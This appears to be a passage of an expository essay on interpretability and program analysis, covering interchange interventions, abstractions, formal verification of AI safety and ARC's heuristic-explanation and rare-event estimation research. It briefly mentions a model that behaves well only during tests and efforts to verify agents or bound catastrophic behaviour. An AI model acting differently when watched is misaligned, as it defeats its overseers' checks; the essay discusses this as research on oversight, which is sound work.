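The researchers found the gender effect in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. They also found a less obvious example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the "carry" from 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this change reliably, but adding a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates could.

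Several other results suggest that the model does not use this feature to add. Removing the two coordinates lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry never does. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produces the corresponding verbs.

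The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof, since other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Researchers disagree about how to interpret directions that are partly disconnected from the output. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues consider interventions on these directions illusory, while Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reply that a faithful representation may include a disconnected part.

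### Limits beyond the shape of the map

Limiting the map's form therefore helps but is not enough. A second check is to test the map on new inputs. When the 2025 study on non-linear maps used different names for training and testing, the maps that had seemed perfect failed. This check rules out maps that have memorised the training names, but not a parasite feature, which can work on new sentences because its two directions also work on them.

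The same study compares this problem to an unresolved debate about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network has learned. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. Alignment maps could face similar tests. An untrained network is also a useful baseline, because a map that succeeds there can't be evidence of anything the network learned. A separate test is to remove the supposed feature and see whether the network needs it for its normal work.

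In program analysis, this problem hardly arises for a standard domain, because the designer fixes what each description means before the analyser runs, independently of the program. An interpretability researcher usually fits α to the network under study because nobody knows in advance how the network represents a concept. Fitting α on one set of inputs and testing it on another restores some of that independence.

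Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a map from activations to symbols. They agree that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient, and ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. Their method creates variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. It then checks whether, up to a linear transformation, the two networks' activations are as similar to each other as each network's activations are to those of its own variants. A score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

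They tested it on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms they built sort the list, and two count. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, the average was 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method assumes that linear similarity captures what matters, and a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

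## Can abstractions built for proofs give understanding?

Most tests of an interpretation start from an explanation that a person has already proposed. Program analysis might also help researchers find explanations, if three claims hold. The first is that a large network has too many parts to follow one by one, so people can understand it only through abstractions. The second is that program analysts know how to build, check and repair abstractions. The third is that a trained network is a program, so the analysts' methods should apply to it.

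### Jenner's commuting diagram

Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) sets out a plan in this spirit. Networks are hard to read partly because weights are an unfamiliar format and partly because there are so many of them. Changing the format doesn't reduce the size. Any neural network is equivalent to a decision tree, for example, but the tree would be too large for anyone to follow. A programmer who wants to understand the Linux kernel starts with the modules and how they interact, rather than reading the source code from top to bottom.

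Jenner looks for a general theory of such simplifications. Let f carry out one step of a computation on a memory state m, and let A keep only some of the information in m. A is a consistent abstraction if there is a step f′ on the simplified states such that

A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every m.

Running the step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then running the simplified step. If we draw the four states as the corners of a square, both routes from m end at the same corner, so the diagram *commutes*. The equation has the same form as the condition for a complete abstraction, but applies to single states instead of sets.

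An abstraction that keeps the whole computation always satisfies this condition, and so does one that maps every state to the same symbol, but both are useless. Jenner therefore adds that an abstraction should be as small or simple as possible and should help predict the aspects of the output we care about.

With these added requirements, the best abstraction depends on the question. For the counter that adds 2 modulo 100, parity is the smallest abstraction that predicts whether the counter will ever reach 51, but predicting when takes 51 groups of numbers. Jenner admits that the requirements are vague and hide much of the difficulty. The agenda contains no theorems or experiments, and it leaves open whether people need to understand a useful abstraction, since a program might use it instead.

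### Proving many things about a system

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Gross about compact proofs, argues in *Verification and transparency* that the two are closely related. In verification, a user states a proposition and a program tries to prove or disprove it. Transparency gives the user something to study, such as source code, that makes many propositions easier to check. The user can notice a pattern, check it, and use the answer to choose the next question. Some tools, such as type signatures, serve both purposes. A type signature states what kind of data a function accepts and returns, which lets a compiler rule out certain errors and helps a reader understand what the function is for.

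But a sound result may be almost uninformative. An analyser could report that a language model gives every possible next word a probability between 0 and 1, which is true of every language model. Filan suggests that proving many properties of a system can itself provide a view of it, much as a mathematics textbook conveys a subject through its theorems. However, a textbook's author chooses theorems that are worth knowing, and nobody selected the constraints in Astrée's huge file for a reader in that way.

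One reader of Filan's post pointed out that a compiler may reject a harmless program because it can't always tell that a faulty line will never run. Filan replied that this is often an advantage, because we may want to exclude systems that we can't check. Certified training similarly gives up accuracy to get networks that are easier for the analyser to verify. But a type signature helps a reader because a programmer wrote it to express an intention, and certified training adds no comparable statement of intent to a network.

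### Who finds the variables?

Astrée's developers could recognise a filter in the code, and they knew from the rules of C what to prove. Interpretability researchers usually have to find both the right descriptions and the facts worth stating in them. CEGAR automates part of this search, but it still needs a starting property and a language that can express the missing idea.

Chris Olah makes a more encouraging comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He likens a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. People manage to reverse engineer compiled programs even when there are far too many possible inputs to test, because the code, like a network's weights, is a finite description of what happens on all of them.

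To use that description, a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one represents. A line such as `y = x + 5` means little until we know what x and y are. Olah concludes that finding the equivalent of variables in a network is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

This is a good reply to the objection that neurons have no labels, because reverse engineers usually have no variable names either. But a compiled program's memory is often easy to divide. Most bytes hold a single thing, partly because programmers find this convenient and partly because processors work on whole bytes. Activation functions similarly encourage each feature to have its own neuron, because they act on one neuron at a time. Even so, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

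The programmer who wrote a compiled program also had particular variables in mind, so a reverse engineer's guess about them can be right or wrong. Nobody had variables in mind for a trained network, and Olah finds it hard even to define a feature. Defining a feature as something people can put into words excludes anything the network has learned that people don't understand. If any function of the input counts, a detector for a mixture of cars and cats is as much a feature as a detector for cars. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that make up a representation, but concedes that this is vaguer.

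Jenner suggests testing methods on transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer. A method's answer can then be checked against the program. Success would show that the method can recover variables that someone put there, but training may not separate variables so cleanly. Program analysis helps most once the variables are known, and Olah considers finding them the central step in understanding a trained network.

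### Properties without a specification

Local robustness takes one line to specify, but honesty is harder. To prove that a language model is honest, we would need a postcondition that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. It would have to compare answers with what the model believes rather than with the facts, because an honest speaker can be mistaken. Interpretability research would therefore have to find the model's beliefs in its activations before the proof could begin.

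Good behaviour in general is no easier to specify. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, although people have long looked for one. The researcher says the most neglected part of ARC's plans is the question of what to align an AI to.

Automatic translation from ordinary language doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that programs usually turn instructions into well-formed formulas but often get the meaning wrong. For instance, "never email a customer without approval" might become a formula that also accepts approval after the email. A verifier could then prove that the agent satisfies the formula and give false assurance. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it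 to complete its tasks safely.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers still want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees, and their plans address several of these objections. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes work on extracting algorithms from a trained network and rewriting them as verified code. The proof would then be about code with meaningful variables instead of neurons. This would limit what the system can do, because some skills are hard to write as code. For example, a physicist can usually program an algorithm that steers a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother.

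The Singapore Consensus also lists models of how an AI affects its environment, which would let a specification include consequences in the world as well as outputs. A proof based on such a model holds in reality only if the model covers everything that can happen there, which is another soundness condition and one that nobody can check by reading code. Other researchers hope to build systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware.

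Guarantees are easier to obtain for the software around a network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access controls limit what a process can read and write. Engineers can state these properties exactly, and a proof eliminates a whole class of vulnerabilities. In the past, few engineers could do such work, but according to the agenda, AI coding agents should make it easier and more common. Even with easier proofs, we would still not know which statement about a network's activations expresses honesty. But a proof about access controls holds whatever the network has learned, so it is useful even if nobody understands the network.

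Critics doubt that guarantees can extend to advanced AI. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about vetting AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that more computing power cannot remove. The limit applies to any sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list one by one, and it arises because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. Like Rice's theorem, such results show that a verifier must miss some cases, but not that it must miss the ones we need, especially if engineers can design the AI to suit the verifier.

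ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government programme, has changed course. According to its director, Nora Ammann, it set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could be useful in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning this required, but later cancelled that part. In May 2026 it narrowed the programme to mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to rapid advances in frontier AI, so the change is not evidence that guarantees are impossible, but it does move the programme towards software, where specifications are easier to write.

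### When abstractions leak

The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2002 that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when the details it hides affect the result anyway. For example, most programming languages let us write 0.1 + 0.2 as if numbers were exact, but a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 often fails because of rounding. *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated*, published by the software consultancy 8th Light, replies that some abstractions don't leak, in the sense that we can trust them completely for what we ask of them. A sound analysis is trustworthy in this sense, though it may return "maybe".

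Jenner's equation must hold exactly for every input. The description "this network outputs the largest of its inputs" therefore fails if the network gets a single sequence wrong, even though it may be the most useful thing we can say about the network. Jenner expects most practical abstractions to be approximate. The equation would then need to hold only approximately over some distribution of inputs, and f′ would give probabilities for the next state. The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues similarly allow for errors.

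Over-approximation keeps an analysis sound despite such leaks, but makes it less precise. Suppose an explanation has 50 steps and each step is wrong on 1% of inputs. If the errors all fall on different inputs, the whole explanation is right on 50% of inputs. If the errors are independent, it is right on about 61%, and if they all fall on the same inputs, it is right on 99%. We can guarantee only 50%, however unlikely that case is.

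### Probabilities instead of possibilities

*Probabilistic abstract interpretation* calculates how likely each description of the values is, instead of only which values are possible. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) applies it to a small network with two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3. Both neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(x1 + x2). An ordinary sign analysis can show only that neither neuron is negative. The probabilistic analysis finds the exact probabilities, which are 4/7 that both neurons are zero and 3/7 that both are positive.

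The method replaces the Galois connection with a matrix and its *Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse*, which comes as close as possible to undoing the matrix. In this example, the matrix adds up the probabilities of all numbers with the same sign, and the pseudo-inverse spreads each total evenly over those numbers.

The even spread is a guess that can be wrong. Suppose each input is −3 or 1 with equal probability. If the two inputs have opposite signs, their sum is always −2. But the method tracks only the signs, so it counts all nine combinations of a negative and a positive number, three of which have a positive sum. It therefore estimates a 5/12 probability that the neurons are positive, when the true figure is 1/4. Zhang and Wiklicky accept this loss of safety to get a more typical picture. The method can also require a lot of memory, since a table of every combination of signs for 20 neurons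 has about 3.5 billion entries.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues more generally against worst-case reasoning. ARC supported the research on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. One reason is that worst-case error bounds build up, as Gross and colleagues found. Another is that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0, but proving this is notoriously hard.

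A *heuristic explanation* starts with an estimate of what to expect if things are unrelated, and revises it when someone points out a connection. For example, an image classifier may have a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron must rule out any other neuron that cancels this signal. A heuristic explanation assumes that no such neuron exists unless someone has found one. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

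Since a heuristic explanation can be wrong, ARC also needs to measure how much it explains. *Surprise accounting* adds two quantities, both in bits. One is the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts it takes as given. The other is how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. Both halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

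| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise of each "true" result from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to state and, on its own, hardly lowers the total. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. For any input, one of the halves must therefore be true, so nothing remains to explain.

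The best explanation in this case is a proof, but surprise accounting can also give partial credit to an explanation that proves nothing, such as noticing the OR gate. It can even favour a lookup table if no explanation has a lower total, such as when a network has memorised facts.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts about obstacles to these plans, which ARC presents on its blog. One difficulty is deciding which facts need an explanation. A language model's knowledge that Canberra is the capital of Australia has no deeper cause inside the network, because it comes from the training data. But an explanation that also treated "the model behaves well when asked" as a bare fact would overlook a model that behaves well only during tests.

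### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, with the same amount of computation. ARC intends to use this to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10^18 random inputs to expect a single catastrophe. But if we know about the three conditions, we can estimate each one's probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results.

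ARC requires such estimates to be *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of this term, but the main idea is that an estimate should never assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, an analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n, because the network's structure gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input. A sound analyser is similarly cautious, but a mechanistic estimate may assume independence without proving it.

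ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the goal is achievable for networks with random weights if the layers are wide enough. The method carries statistics such as averages and correlations from layer to layer, much as an abstract interpreter carries intervals. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code for the hardware.

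The forum post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that average accuracy can be a misleading measure for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million, always guessing zero gives a squared error of only 10^−12. Sampling needs about a million runs to do as well, even though the guess contains no information about the network. ARC therefore also tested its method directly on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as N random runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

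Training creates structure that this method doesn't track, and even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified several neurons that track the largest number so far, some of them leaving out certain positions. It used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But it could not use what it had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

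A network's weights might also hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be disguised so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. This weakens Olah's comparison with reverse engineering, because a finite description may be unreadable in practice. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by monitoring training and recording each structure as it forms, but it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this.

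ARC does not expect people to read the resulting explanations. *Competing with sampling* explains that an algorithm would use them to calculate the estimates, so they could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not" interpretability.
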